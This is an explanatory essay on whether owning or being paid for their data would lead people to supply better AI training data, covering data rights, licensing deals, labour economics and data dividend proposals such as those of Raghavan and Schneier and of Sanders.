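# Would owning their data lead people to supply better AI training data?

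## What owning data could mean, and what makes training data good

Modern AI systems learn from examples. The builders of a language model give it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust it until it predicts the next token well. They then refine it with sample answers and with people's judgments of which answer is better. All of this is training data. Much of it comes from people who wrote a forum post, took a photograph or asked a chatbot a question for their own reasons. These people get no money and little say when a company trains on it.

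Some economists and technologists want to treat data as labour, work that earns pay. They argue that this would be fairer, and they predict that people who owned their data would supply better data. Both "owned" and "better" can mean several things, and the prediction can hold for some meanings and fail for others.

### Pay, withholding and a say in use

"Data ownership" is a bundle of three rights: to be paid for data, to withhold or withdraw it, and to help decide how others use it. The owner of a bicycle can sell it, refuse to lend it and decide where it goes, all because there is only one bicycle. Any number of firms can use copies of the same data at once, so a person can hold any one of the three rights without the others. A government could pay every user for their data without letting anyone withhold it, and a blogger who blocks a company's web crawler withholds data without being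 paid.

Most people today have a limited right to withhold their data and few other rights over it. Authors in the EU can opt out of commercial AI training on their works, according to *Rethinking AI data*, an overview from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. In the United States the law remains unsettled. In the best-known ruling so far, described in the AI Governance Handbook's *Copyright & IP*, a federal judge held in June 2025 that the AI company Anthropic's training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which requires neither permission nor payment. Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion. The authors' claim to money came from how the company had obtained the books, not from its training on them.

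In the EU, a company needs a legal ground under the GDPR, a privacy law, to use personal data. The person's consent is one such ground, but the OECD notes that the company's own "legitimate interest" can also serve. Platform terms set the remaining rules. Since 25 September 2025, Anthropic may train on conversations with its chatbot Claude unless the user switches the setting off; before that, the user had to switch it on. Even after an opt-out, the company may still process chats that it flags for safety review or that users report, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also offers an opt-out, and people can ask it to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses, according to its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. This is weaker than withdrawing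 the data, because information removed from the responses can remain in the training data.

People also struggle to withhold data when they cannot see who has it. The EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training content, and began enforcing this rule in August 2026. AIAL, a Dublin research group, reviewed the summaries that month in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and found no developer that had named the specific websites it crawls.

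Individuals have almost no say in how their data is used. Large rightsholders can write conditions into a contract. For example, the publisher HarperCollins's deal with Microsoft, one of those collected by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, limits how much of a book a model may reproduce word for word. But ordinary users click to accept terms that give the platform sweeping rights of reuse, as Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*.

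### Clicks, published works and work to order

How an owner could improve data depends on how the data is produced. Passive data is a by-product of other activity, such as clicks, location traces and time spent on a page. Published works are things people make for an audience, such as articles, songs, computer code and forum posts, which developers later use for training. Commissioned data, such as labels, ratings, recordings and written answers, is made on request for training.

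Care hardly matters for passive data such as clicks, because nobody can help a model by clicking more carefully. A click is informative because the person was thinking about the page and not about the data. But a script, or someone paid to press a button, can produce fake clicks. Honesty for passive data therefore means only that the event happened as the record shows.

Paying for a published work cannot change how carefully it was written. A newspaper archive from 2015 gets no better when a developer buys a licence in 2026, so payment can improve only what people write next. Honesty depends on whether the reviewer really stayed at the hotel, or whether the named author wrote the text. Authorship has become harder to verify now that, as the OECD observes, low-quality AI-generated material increasingly fills the web.

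Both words have their everyday meaning when data is commissioned. A lawyer who grades a model's draft contract can read every clause or skim, and can report a real opinion or copy one from a chatbot. Even then, the buyer does not always want visible effort. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a company, Mecka AI, that recruits ordinary people to wear motion sensors while they make coffee or repair machines, and turns the recordings into training data for humanoid robots. Someone who makes coffee more elaborately than usual because the sensor is running has probably supplied a worse recording.

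We can therefore infer little about one kind of input from evidence about another. For example, if higher pay makes people label photographs more accurately in an experiment, that is not evidence that it would improve the data from their clicks.

### The parts of quality

Training data is good to the extent that it improves a model. That depends on at least five things, and a dataset can do well on one and badly on another.

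Accuracy is the most obvious quality of good training data. A page that contains "2+2=5" has an error, but how much the error matters is less clear. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on an openly documented family of language models, uses this example to argue that each token in a long document is a small lesson in what follows the text before it, so the wrong sum is one bad lesson among many good ones. The developers keep flawed documents for that reason, and they leave most of their machine-written training text unchecked. The argument works for bulk text but not for someone who sells a single label, because if that label is wrong, the whole contribution is wrong.

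A contribution is honest if it is what its contributor presents it as. Suppose a worker is asked which of two answers is better and always picks the left one without reading either. If the better answer is on the left half the time, half of the labels are accurate, but none are honest. For matters of taste, such as which of two poems a reader prefers, there is no right answer to check against, so the quality of a label depends almost entirely on its honesty.

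Coverage means that the data includes the people and cases that matter. Ten thousand flawless transcripts of speech from one city are accurate but unrepresentative, and a system trained on them will make mistakes with other accents. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the company Pleias and several universities trained small models on text derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. For their size, the models got a high share of their stated facts right, but they lagged well behind on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which the researchers attributed to the limited set of sources.

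Variety is how much the items differ from one another. A thousand rewordings of one pancake recipe may all be correct, but a model learns little from the last nine hundred. *K2-Horizon* treats variety as the main constraint on machine-written data and measures it by compressing the text, since repetitive text shrinks more than varied text.

Novelty is what the data adds to what the developer already has. A second copy of a book is as accurate as the first but worth close to nothing. Quality therefore depends partly on the buyer, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas stress that the same dataset has a different value for firms with different holdings. Contributors can control whether their data is accurate and honest, but they have little control over whether it is new to a developer and usually can't tell.

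From 2027, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act is due to require the data used for high-risk systems to be relevant, representative and free of errors, according to 姚's summary. These criteria include accuracy and coverage, but not a separate test of honesty.

Bad data can be harmful as well as useless. *It's All Training* cites an experiment by the researchers Allen-Zhu and Li in which mixing seven parts of junk with one part of useful text cut a model's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20. Any scheme that draws in more data has to account for the harm done by large numbers of worthless documents, though a stray error in a good document does little damage.

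### How much still comes from people

Developers now use other models to write a large share of their training text, which is called synthetic data. One reason is that, according to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), the growth of high-quality human text can no longer keep up with the growth of computing power. In the *K2-Horizon* family, about 10 trillion of the main corpus's 22 trillion tokens are synthetic. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes another open effort with more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens.

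These totals make people look more dispensable than they are. About 6.5 trillion of the Trinity tokens are web text that a model rephrased, so people wrote the originals. The Pleias corpus is wholly synthetic, but its almost 80 billion tokens were generated from roughly 80 million tokens of mostly Wikipedia text, with each source passage used a hundred times. A sentence by one volunteer editor, careless or careful, can therefore reach the model in a hundred versions.

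A small comparison points the same way. For *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), researchers continued the training of one model on real web text, on synthetic question-and-answer versions of the same documents, or on a mixture. The average scores were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439. The wording hardly mattered, which suggests that the value lay in the underlying documents, though this is a single model and a short run. (They chose the real text in the end, for its slightly better results on knowledge and mathematics.)

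*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) summarizes research finding that synthetic text has more uniform patterns than human writing, and that its range narrows further when developers train each generation of models on the output of the last. Jia and colleagues expect human data to stay necessary for rare cases, specialist fields and anything that involves the physical world.

Nobody outside the companies can tell what share of the leading commercial models' training data comes from humans. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists public datasets, crawled websites, material from partners, users' interactions, synthetic data from the company's earlier models, and examples of office work that it commissioned from experienced professionals. It gives the total for text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", with no breakdown. Anthropic's *Public Summary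 of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, has a similar list and also gives no breakdown. The running scoreboard in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives both documents a D+ for usefulness.

### Who gets paid now

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas first posted their survey of data deals in October 2025 and revised it in August 2026. Of the 24 major deals they list, they say only 7 pay the people who made the data, while the other 17 reward only intermediaries, such as News Corp rather than its journalists and Reddit rather than its users. Seven is a fair rough count of the ordinary deals that pay creators, but their own table doesn't show that all the others pay only intermediaries. They mark payment to creators as unclear for several deals and partial for the image library Shutterstock, and they include the takeover of a software company, where the question hardly arises. They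 also mark an eighth "yes", for the Anthropic book settlement, at about $3,000 a book.

The people in these paying deals earn money by the piece, by the hour or as a share of income. None of the listed terms ties the price to how much the work improved a model. HarperCollins splits $5,000 a title evenly with the author. Independent musicians get between €0.30 and €2 a track, and video makers get $1 to $4 a minute. Journalists at *Le Monde* receive a quarter of the revenue from its AI licences, a share they won through their union. Experts who work through Mercor, which supplies AI developers with specialists, earn an hourly rate.

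Jia and colleagues collected 73 public deals and found 6 that mention sharing revenue with contributors. Only one of the six has a published sum, which is $2,500. Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and passed none of it to the people who wrote the posts. The two surveys cover many of the same deals and miss the private ones, so they are closer to one body of evidence than two.

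People commissioned to produce training data are paid, and the top rates are high. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Most other contributors get a free or subsidised service in return for their data, under terms few of them negotiated.

An individual writer or user has too little data to interest a large developer, which is one reason the platforms keep the money. Data unions and data cooperatives try to solve this by pooling. A data union bargains with data buyers on behalf of its members. A data cooperative belongs to its members, holds their pooled data and lets them decide together how to use it. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) distinguishes unions, which focus on the price and conditions they can get, from cooperatives,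 which focus on their own rules. It describes a cooperative's hold on the pool as "stewardship" because "ownership" implies a power to shut others out. The members keep the rights to their own data.

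## The three main views

A handful of economists and technologists first argued that people would supply better data if they owned it. Some critics expect payment to bring in more data, much of it junk. Others think payment is the wrong remedy, because people hold back or distort their data when they distrust whoever uses it. These views overlap. Glen Weyl, the economist most closely tied to the case for pay, also wants contributors to have some control over what companies collect.

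### Paid owners supply better data

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, made the original case in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). Internet users trade free data for free services, and he argued that this barter doesn't reward people according to what they contribute. Someone who writes forty careful restaurant reviews gets the same search engine as someone who writes none. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff, Lanier, Weyl and colleagues, 2018) later turned this complaint into an economic argument. It contrasted treating data as capital, a by-product for firms to collect, with treating it as labour and paying individual users so that they supply more and better data.

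Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that free services give companies plenty of data about what people buy and watch, but very little about how they do their jobs. People expect to be paid for productive work, and their employers won't give internal records to an AI company for free. Companies get around this by posting small tasks on marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers with little context label material that other people produced. They also collect free answers from people who are trying to do something else, as with reCAPTCHA, the test web users take to prove they are human. The researchers see both practices as ways to avoid paying the people best able to supply good data. Developers now pay some of those people, such as lawyers who grade models by the hour, but this falls far short of every user owning what they post.

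Pay could improve data by making the same people try harder or by attracting better people. Lanier and Weyl stress effort in *Should we treat data as labor?*, a plain-language version of the argument written for the Brookings Institution. They argue that workers respond to incentives by producing higher-quality work. The law professor Eric Posner stresses recruitment in *On cultural monopsonies and data-as-labor*. He imagines that amateur softball players in a public park could charge each spectator for the value their play adds. He concedes that the rule would be impractical, but argues that if it worked, better players would come to the park and the crowd would see a better game.

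The economists' view is that companies don't already pay for better data, even when it is worth paying for, because of monopsony, a market with one or a few dominant buyers. Suppose a platform can get 1,000 contributions at $1 each, or 1,100 at $1.20 each. The extra 100 cost it $320, or $3.20 each, because it must also pay 20 cents more for each of the first 1,000. The platform will therefore turn down contributions that are worth $3 to it, even though people would have supplied them for $1.20.

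In their book *Radical Markets* (2018), Posner and Weyl suggest that the big platforms keep the wage for data at zero, apart from the free services they provide, and that this may lower both the quality and the quantity of data. Posner adds that technology companies benefit from a belief that nobody "works" by using the internet, much as families long treated housework as something a wife did for nothing. He thinks the companies would get better data if they paid for specific contributions, but that they avoid doing so to preserve this belief.

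Some evidence supports the diagnosis. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues cite an experiment by Dube and colleagues, who varied pay at random on Mechanical Turk. The elasticity of supply was well below one, meaning that 10% more pay brought well under 10% more work. The response was smaller still among active members of a Microsoft programme that gives loyalty points for searches on Bing. A buyer has good reason to pay little when suppliers respond so weakly to pay. But this is also a problem for the proposal, because if people hardly respond to pay, raising it won't bring in much more data. The proposal would have to work by improving the data or attracting new contributors, and counting searches by people already in the programme measures neither.

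One user can't break a monopsony by quitting. Weyl told a conference in 2019 that everyone who consents for free undermines anyone who wants fair pay (The Japan Times, 2019). Posner and Weyl propose a data union as the remedy. In one version, members would reach Facebook through the union's own platform. The union could block this access during a dispute, and Facebook would lose advertising revenue as well as data, because the strikers are also its audience.

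Posner and Weyl also want unions to improve quality by vetting members, certifying their work and helping them build skills, as they say industrial unions once did. The Economist reported in 2018, in an article excerpted on Slashdot, that Weyl also expected unions to monitor members' data work and keep reputation scores. A score could make people careful even where nobody can price a single label, because sloppy work would lose them later assignments. But certification only shifts the problem of measuring quality to the union, which would still need a way to detect sloppy work.

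The 2018 group hoped to estimate how much each data point improves a model's predictions and to pay accordingly, rather than pay a flat fee for every click. Jia and colleagues take this further in their 2026 proposal for a data exchange. A developer would describe a task, and the exchange would train small models on samples from many datasets to find the combination that helps most. It would use the results to project the gain for a full-sized model. Developers would bid for the combination or pay in proportion to the predicted improvement, perhaps adding a share of later revenue. The contributors would split the money according to what each had added. They could also form a temporary union for the task and refuse data below a minimum standard.

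Jia and colleagues object that most data deals today are lump-sum purchases, which leave the people who made the data with no financial reason to maintain its quality or keep its records in order after the sale. Their argument links quality to *owning* data, rather than just being paid for it, more closely than any other, because it depends on a stake that continues after the sale. They have not piloted their proposed exchange, and they list gaming among its unsolved problems.

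### Payment buys volume and invites gaming

In *A (Constructive) Critique of Data as Labor*, Kasey Klimes agrees that people whose data makes others rich should share the money, but argues that pay improves information only if it depends on the information's quality. Otherwise it rewards people for flooding the network with poor data. Klimes gives the example of a restaurant review, whose quality is hard to measure in a way that nobody can game. If a platform pays by word count or "helpful" votes, reviewers can pad their reviews or ask friends to vote for them.

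Economists had worked out the underlying problem decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

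In the model, a worker divides effort between a part of the job that the buyer can measure, m, and a part that the buyer can't, u. For a reviewer, m might be the time spent writing reviews and u the time spent making sure they are true. Pay is w = β + αx, where β is a fixed sum, x is a noisy measure of what m produces, and α is the bonus rate. The worker finds effort on either part equally burdensome and will put in a certain amount without any bonus. The work is worthless if u is zero.

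Suppose the reviewer will happily work ten hours, and a batch of reviews is worth u × m. With no bonus, the reviewer doesn't mind how the hours are divided, so the buyer can ask for five of each and get a batch worth 25. Any bonus pays only for hours spent on m, so the reviewer spends them all there, perhaps now working twelve, and the batch is worth 12 × 0 = 0. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a worker who responds eagerly to money, because that response takes hours away from u.

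Few real jobs are that stark. Where the two kinds of effort aren't perfect substitutes and the buyer still can't measure u, the best bonus has the same sign as

B_m − B_u × (C_mu / C_uu).

B_m and B_u are the values to the buyer of a little more visible and hidden effort, respectively. C_uu is the rate at which extra hidden effort gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C_mu is the rate at which it gets harder as the worker does more visible work. If visible work crowds out hidden effort, C_mu is positive and the bonus should shrink, possibly below zero. If visible work makes hidden effort easier, C_mu is negative and the bonus should grow. A translator has to understand a contract to finish translating it, so paying by the finished page may do little harm. Someone judging which of two poems is better can always go faster by reading less, so paying by the judgment may do more harm.

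The theory therefore counts against crude piece rates but doesn't rule out other kinds of pay. It also gives some support to the case for ownership. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a worker who owns an asset whose value depends on the unmeasured effort. This worker bears the loss if the asset is neglected, and so will still take some care of it even when a buyer pays a high rate for output. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why fast-food franchisees hand over at most 10% of their sales and keep the rest, while the managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus.

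A contributor who keeps a share of a dataset's future earnings is a little like the franchisee, since both have a reason to care about flaws that no test will catch. The comparison is imperfect because, in the model, ownership works best when the asset's returns are fairly predictable, and nobody can predict what a set of reviews will earn in five years. One person's care also barely affects the earnings of a pool with millions of members.

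Offering payment to anyone also changes who contributes. It would attract better players to Posner's park, but also people who can't play and want the money. The fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model works only because the worker is willing to make some effort anyway. Someone who came only for the fee would make no effort for a flat payment, and for a bonus would do only what the buyer measures. People who write reviews because a meal was memorable would then compete with people who never ate it. We can't tell from theory alone whether the experts or the impostors would be more numerous.

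Sceptics have a simpler objection to paying for passive data, which is that people produce it without any care that pay could improve. In a 2018 article on Posner and Weyl's ideas, excerpted by The Living Library, The Economist expected much data work to involve activities like liking posts or listening to music. If people earned a cent for every play, they could make money by leaving a song on in an empty room.

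*Big data, bigger dilemmas* (2015), a critical review of research on big data, calls user data overproduced because people generate it with almost no effort or expense. This seems to conflict with the monopsony argument, in which low pay keeps the supply too small, but both could be right about different kinds of data. The web probably has more clicks than anyone needs and very few recordings of how a good nurse hands over a shift. Money could buy permission to make those recordings, which would improve coverage even if the nurse worked the same way as before.

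Some people inside the movement doubt that individual property is the right model. RadicalxChange, the organisation behind the Detroit conference, points to academic work on how data about one person overlaps with data about others. If somebody else is going to sell the same information, you might as well sell it first and for less. Jia and colleagues accept that the price of plentiful, interchangeable data could be driven down in a similar way. When prices fall towards zero, few people will take the time to get their data right.

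### Trust and control matter more than money

According to *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), many people adapt their behaviour to what they think a platform will do with it. But platforms that learn from their users usually assume that those users would have behaved the same way under any other algorithm.

Suppose someone enjoys celebrity gossip but skips every gossip video because one click would fill their feed with it for a week. The log correctly shows no clicks, but it is wrong as evidence of the person's taste, so a company that uses it to train a different model will train that model on a false picture. Passive data can therefore vary in quality even though nobody takes care in producing it.

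The paper's remedy is a "κ-trustworthy" platform, one whose choice of algorithm gives users no reason to strategize and whose users get a benefit of at least κ on average. Users of such a platform behave as though it had no influence on them, and in the paper's model both they and the platform gain.

The platform has to look after users' interests on the matter that made them wary, which is a reason to doubt that payment can replace trust. A person who avoids looking up a symptom for fear that an insurer will find out is unlikely to start because a platform pays a cent per search. But these results are about modelled users. A platform could also meet the definition without giving users any rights over their data, so the argument supports treating users well more directly than it supports ownership.

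People also spoil or withhold data in protest. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how the public can pressure technology companies by deleting data, feeding in misleading data, or giving data to a competitor. More money might settle a dispute about money, but it is less likely to settle one about privacy or biased systems, which the paper also lists as grievances.

Most of the same researchers later wrote advice for companies and governments. *A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) recommends telling people how companies reuse their data, giving them a way to respond, and sharing the revenue. It mentions a University of Minnesota study, which found that people who edit Wikidata, an open database, would lose motivation if others used their work mainly for profit.

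That finding is consistent with wanting either control or pay, since a volunteer who resents somebody else's profit might want a veto or a share of the money. Telling people how their data will be used also carries a risk. Li and colleagues observe that people who understand this may deliberately change their behaviour, and not necessarily for the better.

Stronger proposals would let contributors make the rules. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* imagines a future in which the law requires "data coalitions" to be controlled by their members. Members vote on decisions directly or through delegates, and anyone who dislikes the results can join another coalition. If a coalition can't agree terms with the office chat service Slack, its members may have to do without Slack. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, describes a milder arrangement in which an intermediary would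 let companies or scientists use, say, a person's genomic data on terms that suited them, and the person would keep the rights to the data. The institute counts access to high-quality data among the benefits for companies.

Giving members a vote would most plausibly improve their data by making honesty less risky. A patient who knows that no insurer will see the records has less reason to hide missed doses. The vote itself may matter very little, because one vote among a million gives a person almost no control. Members might care more that the people in charge share their interests, and a well-run charity or public body could offer that without giving them a vote.

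The institutions in these proposals look much like those that advocates of pay want. *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022) likens data cooperatives to labour unions and argues that users should have more knowledge and control as well as more of the rewards. Lanier and Balwit (2020), in *Data Dignity*, hope that payment will make users "aware, able, and motivated" to improve the online world. *Community by Design* (2025) describes data dignity as combining fair pay with recognition and decent working conditions. At the 2019 conference, Weyl said that unions could restrict what companies collect as well as bargain over the price. So if a future union's members do supply better data, it will be hard to tell whether the money or the control was responsible.

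### Is leaving data behind labour at all?

There is also a philosophical dispute, older than the proposals for pay, about whether scrolling through a feed is work. *Big data, bigger dilemmas* recounts Christian Fuchs's 2010 Marxist argument that social media users are exploited in the same way as television audiences, because platforms profit from the "free labor" users put into their posts.

In *Is Data Labor?*, the business ethicist Julian Jonker distinguishes two meanings of "labor". In the everyday sense, labor takes effort and matters enough to come before other things. A professional video game player practising a manoeuvre can tell her family that she is too busy for dinner, but an investment analyst performing the same manoeuvre to unwind can't. Scrolling isn't labor in this sense, which helps explain why many people find the idea of paying wages for it absurd.

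The other meaning concerns bargaining power. Most workers need a job more than any one employer needs them, and much of labour law exists to protect them from the effects of this imbalance. Internet users are in a similar position because a platform loses little when one of them leaves. Jonker concludes that data unions and data strikes are promising even if scrolling is nothing like a job.

Posner gives less weight to the everyday sense of "work." In his example, amateur and professional ballplayers do exactly the same thing on the field, and only custom makes the professional a worker. Unpaid housework was also work, and the custom of not paying for it benefited husbands.

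In *Are We Horses?* (2026), Kim and Vincent ask whether people who use digital platforms are more like horses that leave manure behind or like workers whose efforts create value. They answer that scrolling, clicking and solving reCAPTCHAs can be a "thin form of labor" for firms that depend on data. They think the debate about ownership misses the main issue, which is whether platforms use the data on fair terms. They suggest that unions, strikes and rights to move or erase data might give users modest bargaining power.

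Kim and Vincent may well be right about fairness, but their reply does little to support the prediction that ownership would improve data quality. A stable owner who started paying for manure would not get better manure. If scrolling is labour only in a thin sense, it involves little of the effort that a wage normally improves, so users could win much better terms without supplying better data. Calling data labour supports the prediction only where contributors could have produced better data.

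### The questions of fact

Much of the disagreement over data quality is about six questions. The answers may depend on whether the data is a click, a published review or a commissioned label.

1. How much does a person gain by improving their own data? Lanier's argument needs the reward to follow individual effort. If a careful contributor and a careless one draw nearly the same sum from a common fund, ownership gives neither of them a reason to change.

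2. Does higher pay make people more careful, or does it only make them do more? Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues expect gains in both quality and quantity. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts a loss of care where pay rewards the visible part of a task and the hidden part competes for the same time.

3. Who arrives when anyone can get paid? Posner expects better players and Klimes expects people who game the system. An open scheme will probably attract some of each, so the outcome depends on their numbers and on how cheaply a buyer can tell them apart.

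4. Can a buyer measure quality well enough to pay for it? Klimes and the advocates of data exchanges agree that pay has to follow quality. They differ on whether anyone can build a measure that still works once contributors know what it rewards.

5. Whose data disappears when people can withhold it? A right to refuse might reassure wary people enough to take part honestly. It might also remove experts, minorities or anyone else with unusual data, and leave a dataset that is accurate and lopsided.

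6. Does a say in decisions improve data when pay stays the same? Unions and cooperatives usually offer money and control together, so the useful evidence will come from cases where people got one without the other.

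## Would a data dividend reward good data?

A data dividend is a payment to the public, or to all users of a service, funded by firms that rely on their data. The largest schemes for paying people for their data would work this way, and most of them would pay careful and careless contributors the same amount.

### Five proposals

Gavin Newsom took up the idea soon after he became governor of California. In his *State of the State Address* (2019), he said he had asked his team to develop a data dividend and told Californians that "your data has value, and it belongs to you". He didn't say which companies would pay, how much, or who would get the money. StateScoop, a news site that covers state governments, reported at the time that Mark Warner, a US senator, had suggested consumers might get up to 25% of the value their data creates. It also reported that Newsom's idea had no legislative sponsor.

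The Los Angeles Times column *Newsom and lawmakers bow to Google, sticking it to the news industry* (2024) reports that nothing came of Newsom's data dividend proposal. In 2024 Newsom opposed two bills that would have made platforms such as Google help pay for news, one of them through a levy worth about $1 billion a year. A negotiator told the paper that Newsom saw both as taxes. By June 2026 he was calling for the federal government to own a stake in AI companies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Newsom urges a national 'billionaires' tax' while fighting one in California* (2026).

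Newsom's speech prompted a group of scholars, including Nicholas Vincent and Hanlin Li, to work out a data dividend that the state could adopt at once. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) had pointed out in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* that there was little guidance to build on. The California Data Dividends Working Group's *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020) grew into a 2021 report from the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, called *A Data Dividend that Works*. The group proposed taxing companies according to their "data dependence", or how far their business relies on collecting and storing user data. A press release from the institute describes a charge per user that only the most data-dependent firms would pay.

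The money would go to education, public wifi and savings schemes, and nobody would be paid for their own data. The group argued that data is valuable mainly in bulk, and that a market in personal data could push poor people into selling their privacy.

The computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier proposed in a Politico article, *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data* (2023), that big technology companies pay $0.001 or more for each word their models generate, with similar fees for images. The Commerce Department would split the money equally among all US residents or, in the version on their policy page, *The AI Dividend* (2023), among all adults. They expected each person to receive a couple of hundred dollars a year. If the money came only from text, a $200 payment would require about 200,000 generated words per recipient at the minimum rate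 of $0.001.

Companies that paid the fee would get a licence to train on public data, so the plan would pay most people for their data but give them no power to withhold it. It would exempt hobbyists, small American businesses, and any system trained entirely on private data whose creators had agreed to AI use when they made it. Congress has not enacted the plan. The policy page and the article are both dated 29 June 2023.

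US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much bigger scheme in June 2026. Under his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would issue new stock to the public until it owned half of each company. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A yearly payout of 5% would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. The cheques could be smaller, because the bill lets Congress spend some of the payout on needs such as health care and housing. Sanders expects the cash to come from the companies' dividends. He conceded that many of the companies don't yet make a profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

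Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Its chances may have improved since then, because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and President Trump has talked about giving the public a stake in AI companies. But Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill Sanders plans to bring back in January is a different one, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

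Vincent (2026) responded to an early outline of Sanders's plan by proposing a tax that companies could avoid. Tax authorities would presume that a share of the profit from any highly capable AI system came from the "data commons", which includes Wikipedia, public posts, open-source code and records of clicks. A company could lower its bill by showing that the system's capabilities came from data it had licensed or otherwise acquired fairly. In Vincent's example, a system earns $10 billion a year in rents (profits beyond a normal return) and the presumed share is 50%, so $5 billion is taxable. If the company can show that it fairly acquired half of the data that mattered, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion.

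To do this, the company would list its datasets, document how it obtained each one, and record how heavily it used them. It would also experiment with changing the mixture of data to see which capabilities get worse. Independent auditors would review the evidence. In June, Vincent asked readers whether the idea was "too crazy" and hoped to turn the blog post into a white paper.

### Mostly an argument from fairness

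Newsom wanted consumers to share in the wealth their data creates. The California Data Dividends Working Group called its tax a way to recover "unpaid wages" for work people do collectively. Sanders's bill includes a finding that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" the creative work of hundreds of millions of people. The bill would also tax makers of AI chips and advanced robots, so a company's tax would depend only loosely on how much human data it used.

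Raghavan and Schneier cite data quality as a reason to keep dividend shares equal. They argue that paying people by the word would encourage "endless drivel", some of it written by AI. They also think generative AI needs variety, and therefore needs data from people who write badly or rarely.

Vincent comes closest to promising better data, listing models trained on "higher-quality, consented data" among the benefits that clearer rules for trading data would bring to AI users. But Vincent's essay is mostly about licensing, and consent doesn't guarantee quality, since someone can willingly license a careless transcript.

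Most of the people who proposed these plans never said they would reward care, so it would be unfair to call the plans failures for not doing so. But the plans have more prominent political backers than any other scheme to pay for data, and a voter who has heard that paid contributors supply better data might expect a dividend to improve data too.

### What care earns

Consider someone who spends ten extra minutes checking a post about a medicine before publishing it. If the dividend is a fixed sum, those ten minutes earn nothing. If it rises with the companies' revenue, they earn something, but the writer has to share it with everyone else. The writer's own return is

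s × ΔV / N,

where ΔV is the revenue that the extra care adds, s is the share of revenue that companies pay out, and N is the number of people who split the payout equally.

Suppose the care adds $1 of revenue, companies share half of it, and 100 million people get a payment. The writer gets $0.000000005. In a data union of 1,000 members who split their own earnings, it would be $0.0005. If someone could measure exactly what each contribution added and pay for that alone, it would be $0.50. (Whether anyone can measure this is a separate and difficult question.)

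At $15 an hour, ten minutes of checking costs the writer $2.50, so it would have to earn the writer at least that much to pay for itself.

| Who shares the payout | Writer's return if care adds $1 | Revenue the care must add to repay $2.50 of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | $0.000000005 | $500 million |
| A union of 1,000 | $0.0005 | $5,000 |
| The writer alone | $0.50 | $5 |

Very few forum posts are worth $500 million, and even in the small union, checking a post would rarely pay for itself. A more generous dividend wouldn't help much, because paying out all the revenue instead of half would only double the figures in the middle column. A union that wants careful members therefore needs another way to encourage them.

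This is an example of free-riding, where people share a benefit whether or not they helped produce it. Suppose each of the 100 million people could add $1 of revenue with ten cents' worth of effort. If they all did, each would get 50 cents and be 40 cents better off. But anyone who skipped the effort would still get 50 cents, less a tiny fraction of a cent, so everyone has a reason to skip it.

The real proposals would reward care even less directly than the formula suggests. Raghavan and Schneier's fee depends on the number of words that models generate, so better data would increase the fund only if people asked for more text. A model that gave the same answer in 50 words instead of 100 would bring in half the fee. Under Sanders's plan, an extra dollar of company value would add 50 cents to the fund and 2.5 cents to the yearly payout, which the whole country would share. The 2021 plan would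 pay contributors nothing directly, but it might improve coverage by accident, since public wifi could bring in data from people who are now mostly offline.

One advantage of an equal split over piece rates is that it doesn't reward junk. Someone who uploads ten thousand machine-written reviews gets the same dividend as someone who uploads none. This avoids the padding and vote-trading that Klimes expects when platforms pay for reviews. As far as money is concerned, a flat dividend should leave data quality about the same.

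Vincent's avoidable tax is different because it would change what companies want to buy. Suppose the tax rate were 40%, a figure that isn't in his proposal. In his example, accounting for half of the data would save the company $1 billion, so it would still save money if it spent less than $1 billion more on licensed data. Some of that spending might go to people who can produce good data on request. The experiments should also prevent a company from claiming tax relief for a well-documented but worthless archive.

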